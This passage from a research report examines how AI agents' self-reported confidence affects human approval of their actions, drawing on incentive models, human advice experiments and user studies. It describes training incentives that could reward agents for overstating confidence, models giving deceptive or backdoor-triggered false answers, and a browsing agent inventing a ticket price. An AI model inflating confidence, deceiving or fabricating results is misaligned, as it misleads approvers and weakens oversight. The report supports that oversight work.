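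Where the conditions hold, the pressure to exaggerate could be far stronger than in the example. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, accuracy also has a weight of 1, and a refused action earns nothing for the task. Approval of an action with a 60% chance of success is worth 0.6 points on average, while claiming 100% lowers the expected accuracy score by only 0.16. Even with the bar at 100%, exaggerating would raise the model's expected total for every action with more than about a 38% chance of success. For any bar to separate actions above a 90% chance from those below it, accuracy would need about 90 times the weight of task completion. Lovén and Tarkoma recommend either giving accuracy more weight or making approval less rewarding.

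Both papers also assume that the developer scores every report, including those for refused actions, which may have no outcome to score. If the developer rewards approved actions with 1 minus the Brier score and gives nothing for refused ones, the score itself gives the agent a reason to seek approval. An agent with a 50% chance of success that claims 90% would expect a reward of 0.59 if approved. If the developer only subtracts the Brier score as a penalty, and refused actions carry no penalty, the incentive can reverse. An honest report of 90% carries an average penalty of 0.09, so an agent that gains only 0.0064 from approval would do better to understate its confidence and be refused.

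Even where exaggeration would increase a model's reward, training might not produce it. Lovén and colleagues prove that calibration is unstable under one common training method, but only if the model's reports vary randomly in a particular way that sometimes takes them past the approval threshold. If the threshold is sharp, a model that starts out honest and tries only slightly higher figures will lose accuracy and gain nothing, so it may stay honest. Many current models already report too much confidence. For them, the reward for approval is more likely to weaken calibration training than to create a new habit of exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether inflation would appear when a model is trained under these incentives.

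### Whether models state more confidence than they hold

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of confidence that models report in their answers. "Belief" is how likely the answer is to be correct, and "commitment" is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Another model used the question, the written reasoning and the correct answer to judge whether each answer was deceptive.

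In some tests, the researchers told the models to give a false answer. Average belief in these answers was 0.05 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while commitment was between 0.21 and 0.85. On one set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 when the researchers also demanded maximum certainty, but its belief stayed below 0.10. These cases show that models can sound certain when told to, but not that they would exaggerate on their own.

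Other tests put the models in situations with conflicting goals or outside pressure, without asking for false answers. With a neutral prompt, the judge marked 47% of Qwen's answers and 57% of GLM's as deceptive on one benchmark, and 27% and 22% on another. In both models' deceptive answers, average commitment exceeded average belief by 0.03 to 0.31. In their other answers, belief was equal to or higher than commitment. When the researchers showed the models their deceptive answers again in a new conversation, belief was still lower for those answers (0.16 to 0.56) than for the others (0.77 to 0.81).

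This spontaneous gap is the closest evidence here to strategic overstatement, but it isn't the same as inflating a probability. The commitment question was about defending an answer whether or not it was true, and a lawyer can firmly defend a claim they think is probably false. The models usually gave a low probability that their deceptive answers were correct. These probabilities separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. An approval request should therefore ask how likely the action is to succeed rather than how strongly the agent stands behind it.

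Some false answers, however, came with high belief. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. For two of these models, belief in the false answers averaged 0.84 and 0.87, about as high as for correct answers, so asking either model for a probability would not have warned an approver.

In the main tests, the models also gained nothing by reporting a higher belief figure, since nobody used it to decide whether to approve an action. Their candid answers therefore don't show what a model would report after training in which a higher figure led to approval and a greater reward.

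## What experiments with self-interested human advisers show

Whether AI models would learn to overstate their confidence to win approval is an open question. Psychologists have tested people in a similar position, advisers who earn more when someone acts on their advice. Most of these experiments test what happens when the recipient learns about the adviser's conflict of interest.

In the database example, a conflict-of-interest disclosure might read "This agent's training rewarded it for winning approval", which gives the approver a reason to discount the request, whereas "Confidence: 90%" gives them a reason to rely on it. The disclosure experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of the number itself. They do show how people with a stake in a decision give advice, and whether a warning beside a self-report would be likely to protect the approver.

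### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of six jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds and could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. In half of the conflicted groups, the estimator saw a note in large type disclosing this incentive.

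In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) repeated the test with the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Only the advisers saw the houses' tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser advised the same estimator on all four houses. Conflicted advisers earned the most when their estimator's figure was at least $50,000 too high. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive wrote it out by hand.

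The jars held $18.16 on average, and the houses sold for about $190,400 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Coins: advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: recipient's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
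| Houses: adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Houses: advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: recipient's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: recipient's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated in both experiments, and more so when the recipient knew about the conflict. In the experiment with houses, their advice was about $31,000 above their private estimates when the conflict was hidden and about $52,000 above when it was disclosed. Recipients discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough, because disclosure raised the average advice by about $19,000 and the discount by only about $14,000.

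In the coin experiment, recipients earned 21% less with disclosure, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the house experiment, they earned 36% less, which was significant. Advisers earned more with disclosure in both experiments, but neither increase was significant.

In the coin experiment, the average estimate with disclosure was within two cents of the jars' average value, because people tend to underestimate coins in a jar and the exaggerated advice offset this. But individual estimates were more scattered, missing by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 without disclosure. The house experiment is the better test because advisers without a conflict judged the prices fairly well. Learning the true values in the later rounds didn't measurably help recipients in either experiment, but there were only two or three such rounds.

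### Why disclosure can make advice worse

One explanation is strategic exaggeration, where advisers raise the figure because they expect the recipient to discount it. Another is moral licensing, where advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes follow-up tests of two effects of disclosure, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. Many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected recipients to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first.

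An AI agent could strategically exaggerate its confidence without any human psychology. In the incentive model, when an approver raises the bar from 90% to 98%, the agent reports 98% for many of the same actions. If approvers discount an agent's reports during training, and the training rewards approval, higher reports will earn more reward whether or not the model represents what approvers expect. The coin and house experiments don't test this, because the advisers adjusted their advice by thinking about the recipient.

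Moral licensing is a poorer guide to AI. It requires a sense of obligation that a warning can weaken, and experiments on people can't show whether a language model has anything similar. A model might still imitate the pattern because it learned from text written by people who reason this way. A developer could tell an agent, for a random half of its requests, that the approver knows about its incentives, and then compare the confidence it reports with and without the warning. The comparison would show whether the warning made the reports worse, but not whether licensing or strategic exaggeration was the cause.

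### Why recipients discount too little

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even if they know the number is worthless. Psychologists call this anchoring. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population, then 281 million. Before answering, they considered whether the true figure was above or below a suggested one, which for the population was either 422 million or 141 million. Some read that the suggestion was random, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

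The same thing happens when the person suggesting the number has an obvious interest in it. In a mock trial that Cain cites, the median award was $15 million among jurors who heard a plaintiff ask for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million among those who heard a request for $50 million to $150 million, although the judge had told them that such requests weren't evidence.

Recipients also have to judge how far a disclosed conflict has distorted the advice, and they may judge wrongly. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more and find the post more persuasive, though less so when they thought carefully about the disclosure. Experts may ignore a disclosed conflict. Maderer (2019), in *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations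 of Peer Reviewers*, describes research in which journal reviewers made about the same judgments whether or not they saw the authors' disclosures.

Anchoring is the mechanism most likely to carry over to AI, because it arises in the recipient's own judgment and occurs even with random numbers. An approver who would have given the database command a 60% chance might settle on 80% after reading "Confidence: 95%", despite a note that the agent tends to be overconfident. Participants in the experiments estimated quantities, while an approver makes a yes-or-no decision, so anchoring changes the decision only when it moves the approver's estimate past the break-even probability. But because people discount poorly, any scheme that expects the approver to correct an inflated figure mentally has a problem. If the developer knows that reports are 10 points too high, it is safer for software to subtract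 the 10 points before anyone sees the number.

### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

In the coin and house experiments, recipients tried to be accurate but failed. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people may also follow advice they know to be bad.

One experiment paired strangers as chooser and adviser, and offered the chooser a roll of one of two dice with different prizes. Nearly everyone in a pretest preferred die A, whose top prize was a $20 voucher. An adviser with a conflict of interest got a roll too, but only if the chooser picked die B. The chooser could see all the prizes and decided in front of the adviser. When advisers recommended B without mentioning their interest, 53% of choosers picked it (the 2011 summary by Loewenstein and colleagues gives 52%). When advisers disclosed their interest, 81% did.

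Choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable rejecting it and more pressure to help the adviser. The researchers compare this to giving money to a panhandler, because the disclosure acts as a request for a favor. Further experiments varied the situation, and the table shows how many choosers followed a recommendation to take the worse die.

| Situation | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Outside source discloses |
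|---|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% | |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 36% | 82% | |
| Only the adviser knows one of the prizes | 64% | 87% | |
| Disclosure in the chooser's instructions | | 84% | 52% |
| As above, and the adviser knows about it | | 92% | 72% |
| As above, but the adviser doesn't know | | 92% | 47% |
| Choice made after the adviser has left | 15% | 59% | |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | |

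In the last of these situations, choosers could reconsider after the adviser left. The share choosing the worse die then fell from 88% to 50% with disclosure, while nobody changed their mind without it.

Disclosure by an outside source removed most of the extra pressure, especially when the adviser didn't know about it. There is less evidence that outside disclosure protected anyone. After it, 52% of people followed bad advice, about the same as the 53% who did so with no disclosure in the original experiment, although the two groups were in separate experiments with slightly different prizes.

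Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* identifies a related worry, that rejecting the advice after a disclosure will seem to accuse the adviser of bias. This worry also diminished when an outside source made the disclosure.

These results depend on another person who stands to lose something or take offense. An agent doesn't lose a voucher when an approver refuses its database command, and we would need separate evidence that people feel a similar awkwardness toward software. The pressure could also come from a coworker who started the agent and is waiting for the result. A refusal would disappoint the coworker, and a request that mentions this may have some of the effect of the adviser's disclosure. The stakes were also small in the experiments, where choosers gave up a better chance at a gift card, while an approver who wants to be obliging could lose a company's data.

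### When disclosure helps

A later replication of the house-price experiment confirmed that advisers give more biased advice when they have to disclose a conflict. It found little or no effect on recipients' judgment. Recipients' estimates were not reliably higher or less accurate, and they did not reliably discount the advice more. Across the two experiments combined, recipients still earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on recipients.

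Disclosure can also make advisers less biased. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that its effect depends on what advisers consider normal in their role. Among participants playing the role of an adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Among professional financial and medical advisers, who often learn to put clients first, it typically reduced bias.

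Cain, who helped run the original experiments, disputes some of the favorable evidence. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), he and Banker argue that disclosure works best where lies are unrealistically easy to identify. In one experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often showed recipients that the advice had been outside it. In another, recipients could choose to impose sanctions that automatically punished any adviser who had lied. Some of Sah's medical advisers knew they were recommending the clearly worse option, while the financial advisers could plausibly have believed their advice. Cain and Banker add that real conflicts usually cause unintentional bias, which a physician who sincerely believes in a treatment can't correct just by wanting to be honest.

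Their objection matters for self-reports because a confidence figure is easy to defend. A report of 90% may have been accurate even if the action fails, and an approver would need more than a hundred outcomes to detect 10 points of inflation. An overconfident agent is also more like the sincere physician than the liar. The conditions that kept advisers honest in the favorable experiments are therefore mostly missing when one approver reads one request.

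Disclosure has a clearer benefit when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers were told the exact number of filled dots in a large grid, while recipients saw only a small corner. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired again, and their advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 without disclosure. In the next experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the recipient's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, but only 33% did when they knew the recipient would learn of their choice. Disclosure also reduced the average exaggeration in their advice from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients who were accurate rose from 14% to 35%.

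In a further experiment, some advisers could also decide whether to disclose a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers chose to have the conflict, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was mandatory. Recipients in the voluntary group learned when an adviser had declined to disclose, so declining looked suspicious.

An AI agent can't turn down the rewards used in its training, but its developer can change them. If developers had to tell customers whether approval affected an agent's reward, some might remove that reward, which would be more useful than any warning to the approver. Results outside the laboratory suggest that not all developers would do so. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on a 2010 US law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. The law hardly changed the average payment but led to higher payments to fewer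 doctors.

### A second opinion

People find it easier to discount conflicted advice when they can compare it with something. Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it nearly at face value, with or without disclosure. Participants who also heard from an adviser without a conflict gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only under four conditions:

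- a disclosure identified the unbiased advice as unbiased
- a disclosure identified the other advice as coming from a conflicted source
- the conflicted advice was clearly biased
- both pieces of advice arrived at the same time

A developer can label an agent's self-report and an independent estimate and show them together. The remaining condition is harder to meet because moderate inflation doesn't look like bias. If the agent reports 95% and the independent estimate is 85%, both numbers seem plausible, but they lead to opposite decisions when the break-even probability is 90%.

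*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) also found that disclosing conflicts improved people's decisions when unbiased advisers were available. But people judged poorly whether they needed unbiased advice, which is a reason not to rely on an approver to request the second estimate. The paper also found that disclosure may hurt people when the conflicted advice is sound. Similarly, a warning beside an accurate report of 97% confidence could lead an approver to refuse a good action.

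### Confidence as a way to sell advice

A smaller group of experiments tests stated confidence itself. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) paid people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and let them buy advice. Buyers saw each adviser's stated confidence before paying, but not the advice. More confident advisers sold more. When several advisers competed for the same buyer, they grew more overconfident over successive rounds. This didn't happen when the buyer could only accept or reject a single adviser. Buyers became warier of advisers who had been wrong, but not enough to cancel the advantage of sounding sure.

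Other researchers have found that overconfident advisers lose credibility when their mistakes come to light. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses in a court case. They found the highly confident witness more believable at first, but after learning that both had made an error, they placed more trust in the one who had been less sure about the mistaken detail.

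This correction depends on the recipient learning about the error. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers whose answers they knew were wrong. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less willing to pay to see an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded confident.

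The last finding is a particular concern for approval requests. With the database example's payoffs, a dry run is worthwhile at almost any confidence between 20% and 98%, so reporting high confidence does harm if its only effect is that the approver skips the dry run. Tests with AI are needed to show whether its reported confidence discourages checking in the same way.

Competition can raise the confidence that agents report even if the agents don't want anything. If companies choosing between agents prefer the one that sounds surer, developers have a reason to sell agents that report high confidence, even if training never rewarded the agents for getting approval. Companies can counter this more easily with AI than with human advisers, because software can record every report and outcome. An approval request could then show how often the agent had been right when it reported 90% confidence,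 without any extra work for the approver.

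## How people respond to the confidence an AI displays

Confident human advisers persuade people even when they are wrong, as long as nobody sees their errors. In comparable experiments with AI, people see a suggestion with a percentage or a label such as "high confidence" and decide whether to accept it. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, such as approving a harmful command, and underreliance is rejecting correct output, such as blocking a useful command.

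### Following the label

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right, compared with about 26% of the answers people gave alone in a pilot test.

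On eight of the twenty puzzles, the confidence label was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first answer and their last. On seven others the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium labels.

The labels strongly influenced whether participants accepted a suggestion. When a right suggestion contradicted a participant's wrong answer, the ratio of rejection to acceptance was 0.5 with a high label and 6.0 with a low one. When a wrong suggestion contradicted a right answer, the ratio of acceptance to rejection was 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one. Participants also rated confident suggestions more useful than unconfident ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the suggestion made much less difference to the ratings (2.21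 against 2.09).

The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", separated right from wrong suggestions much better than calibration requires. On the matched puzzles, every right suggestion had higher confidence than every wrong one, which is an AUROC of 1. Coding agents judging their own work mostly score between 0.5 and 0.8. The 20-point gain therefore came from an almost ideal signal.

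The results of the whole experiment may better indicate what an approver would get from a real agent. Participants saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, so a high or low label correctly indicated whether the AI was right in only 8 of 15 cases. The matched and mismatched sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

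People don't always follow an AI's confidence closely. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

### Advice with and without a confidence display

All of Fregosi and colleagues' participants saw a label, so the results don't show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) makes that comparison. In the study, 135 people sorted distorted images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only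 the classifier's top choice. Others saw the categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

The display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, made no significant difference with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst. If people would have got 70% right without the display, they would get about 73% right with the best classifier and about 64% with the worst.

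The display also made people rely more on the weaker classifiers. The odds that people would change their answer rose 56% with the worst classifier and 41% with the middle one, but fell 30% with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration misled people, because the worst classifier's confidence was also the least accurate. The experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of the classifier's accuracy, and the display added the classifier's alternative answers as well as its confidence. If calibration is the explanation, displaying confidence would do the most harm on tasks that agents mostly fail, where their calibration errors also tend to be largest.

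Leaving out the confidence figure is also a problem, because people then infer the AI's confidence from its writing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who never saw these probabilities, scored 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

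In further experiments, the researchers had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which strongly affected readers' estimates of the models' accuracy. When the researchers selected only the cases where the phrase agreed with the model's token probability, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

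This is good evidence that people can use expressed confidence when it is informative. The evidence supports self-report only where a model's stated confidence is as informative as its token probabilities, and several studies have found that it is less informative.

Better estimates did not help participants choose better answers themselves. Most didn't know enough to improve on the model's answers, even when they had reason to doubt them. An approver, by contrast, can refuse a doubtful database command, or try it on a copy first, without knowing the right command, so confidence information could be more useful in approval decisions than in these quizzes.

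### Noticing overconfidence

An approver could discount an overconfident agent, but only after noticing the overconfidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed the city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. They were split into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

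After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then did 30 more. In a second experiment with new participants, the researchers added support during practice by telling people which kind of AI they had, showing them after each photo whether their final answer was right, and reporting the overall accuracy at the end.

| | AI claims 60% | AI claims 70% | AI claims 80% |
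|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the miscalibration, without support | 29% | | 26% |
| Recognized the miscalibration, with support | 76% | | 74% |
| Misuse, without support | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Misuse, with support | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse, without support | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Disuse, with support | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy, without support | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
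| Gain in accuracy, with support | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Misuse means switching to a wrong suggestion, and disuse means not switching to a right one. Disuse is high in every group, probably because the measure also counts photos where the person already had the right answer.

Without support, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing among the three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as people with the accurate AI did. They switched to more wrong answers than people with the accurate AI, and their accuracy rose by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9. However, participants in the first experiment were never told which answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own.

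An exaggeration of only 10 points caused this loss. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated their success by more than 30 points on average. But even the overconfident AI improved people's accuracy. The study had no group that saw the AI's answers without percentages, so it can't show whether hiding the inflated figures would have worked better.

### What warnings change

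With support, 74% of participants recognized that the AI was overconfident. The researchers had explicitly told them this, so the figure mostly measures whether they remembered and believed what they had read. About a quarter still gave a different answer.

The support reduced misuse from 41% to 32%, close to the level with the accurate AI. But it also raised disuse from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People lost trust in the AI's percentages, and their trust in its answers also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as good as before.

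The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so a participant who took the example literally would have discounted the AI's stated confidence too much. The second experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, because every participant got both.

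The lack of improvement matters less for approvals than for a photo quiz, where accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad. In the database example, a wrong approval loses nine times as much as a wrong refusal, so a warning that made approvers more reluctant in general could raise their total payoff even if they made just as many mistakes. The same warning would lower their total payoff where wrong refusals lose more than wrong approvals.

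### Learning from experience

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common color in a display of moving dots. Each color had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly.

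When participants worked with an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They had learned that this AI's answers were usually wrong unless its confidence was above about 75%.

One group saw an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. The participants' accuracy also improved, from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. This matters if models are most confident when they make things up, as Mason and Anand reported.

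These results are the best reason to think approvers could cope with miscalibrated self-reports. But the AI's confidence in this experiment was exceptionally informative. The researchers calculate that an ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. If the AUROC had been 0.60, with the same kind of distributions, even someone who knew the best cutoff would have judged only about 57% correctly. At 0.77, the average for agents' stated confidence on software problems in the study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, that person would have judged about 70% correctly. Approvers can learn from experience to adjust for confidence that is too high, but this, like recalibration, doesn't make the confidence more informative.

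An approver would also learn more slowly, since refused actions usually have no outcome to learn from, and would lose more while learning. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, so people who accepted 62% of the wrong ones made about three mistakes this way in the first ten trials. If each mistake were a failed database command, an approver would lose 27 points on those three.

### How an AI's confidence spreads to its users

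An AI's displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and gave their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated.

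People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. The typical gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations and was still about 0.3 smaller after the AI was gone. Some people became more confident and others less, so a general boost from having help doesn't fully explain the change.

The AI's confidence was justified for the AI but too high for most of the people who moved toward it. Participants working alone were right only 64% of the time. In the second of three stages, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. Before participants encountered the AI, the more confident ones tended to be slightly more accurate. That relationship disappeared in the second stage and did not return in the third.

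Half of the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right. This feedback weakened the effect, and in the last stage this group's gap was no longer significantly smaller than at the start. Without feedback, almost all of the change persisted.

The researchers also varied the AI's role. It advised one group, worked as an equal partner with another, and made decisions while a third group only watched, much as a supervisor watches an automated system. The role made no significant difference, so seeing the AI's confidence may be enough to produce the effect. No group worked without an AI or saw its answers without its confidence, so some of the change could have come from practice, although accuracy stayed the same throughout.

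An approver who reads "Confidence: 95%" on dozens of requests might become more confident in their own quick check of each command without getting any better at spotting a dangerous one.

People can be less likely to defer to the AI when they are more confident in their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds that people would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Among participants who received AI advice in the income experiment, those with worse-calibrated confidence rejected more of the AI's correct predictions and accepted fewer of its wrong ones.

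A developer could therefore try to improve the approver's own calibration. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to do this: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, having them treat predictions as bets, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering why they might be wrong and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, though the former took more mental effort. Calibrating people's self-confidence reduced underreliance on AI advice and improved their results, but it did not reduce overreliance, so it is less useful for high-risk approvals.

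### More confidence without more accuracy

Displays that look informative can discourage people from checking an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways to mark uncertainty in a language model's answer. When individual tokens were marked, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at finding its errors. When relations were marked (the claims that connect one thing to another), people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they didn't agree with it more often.

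Of these formats, a single rating for the whole answer is the closest to "Confidence: 90%". It made people less confident in their final answers, which could be useful when an approver is about to run an irreversible command. The drop in checking appeared with the relation marks, so the study gives no clear sign that a single overall rating also reduces checking.

Explanations can raise confidence in a similar way. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* got 37% of the answers right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. They also relied too little on the AI, even though the researchers had told them it had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Telling people an AI's track record is evidently not enough to make them use it well.

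In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found false confidence among people reviewing an agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web to complete tasks and records its steps. In an early study with 12 people, participants often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and made one up, and only three of the six participants noticed.

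A later study, also with 12 people, tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements with check marks and set out the agent's assumptions. People judged 77% of the results correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The size of this increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to a very large effect.

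The interface displayed no confidence figure, but it showed a check mark whenever the trace recorded that the agent had met a requirement, even if the trace was wrong. One participant said the check marks made the system seem "100% confident". An approval request can therefore convey certainty even when the developer has left out a confidence figure.

### Choosing answers and authorizing actions

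In nearly all of these experiments, people chose answers or judged finished work, and a mistake lost them a few cents at most. An approver decides whether an action happens. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) suggests that people treat answers and actions differently. Twenty university students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom to offer advice and do low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, some regretted delegating the task even though they rated the result a success. People this cautious might give less weight to a confidence figure than the participants in those experiments did.

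Other differences could make an approver rely on the confidence figure more. In most of the experiments, people committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's. An approver usually sees the proposed command and the confidence figure together, and may have no independent opinion to compare them with. Most of the experiments also used an AI that was wrong 20% to 50% of the time. An approver whose agent rarely fails would get far less practice at catching mistakes.

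A search of recent research found no experiment that varied the confidence an agent displayed to people approving its actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' stated confidence may mislead users, and lists studies of how to communicate an agent's uncertainty as future work. A direct test would show people the same requests with no confidence figure, an accurate one or an inflated one, then count how many harmful actions they approved and how often they checked before deciding.

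The closest available study uses real approval decisions but varies the evidence, not the confidence the AI displays. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests were for actions that broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoice data.

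| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% |
| Details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, organized to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganizing the same facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. With the payoffs of the database example, decisions like these would be better than refusing everything only if fewer than about 28% of requests were unsafe, or about 16% with the short description.

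In the invoice scenario, even if the AI had reported an accurate 99% confidence that the file would reach the auditor, the approver wouldn't have learned from it that the file contained the raw data.

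## Confidence estimates that do not come from the agent

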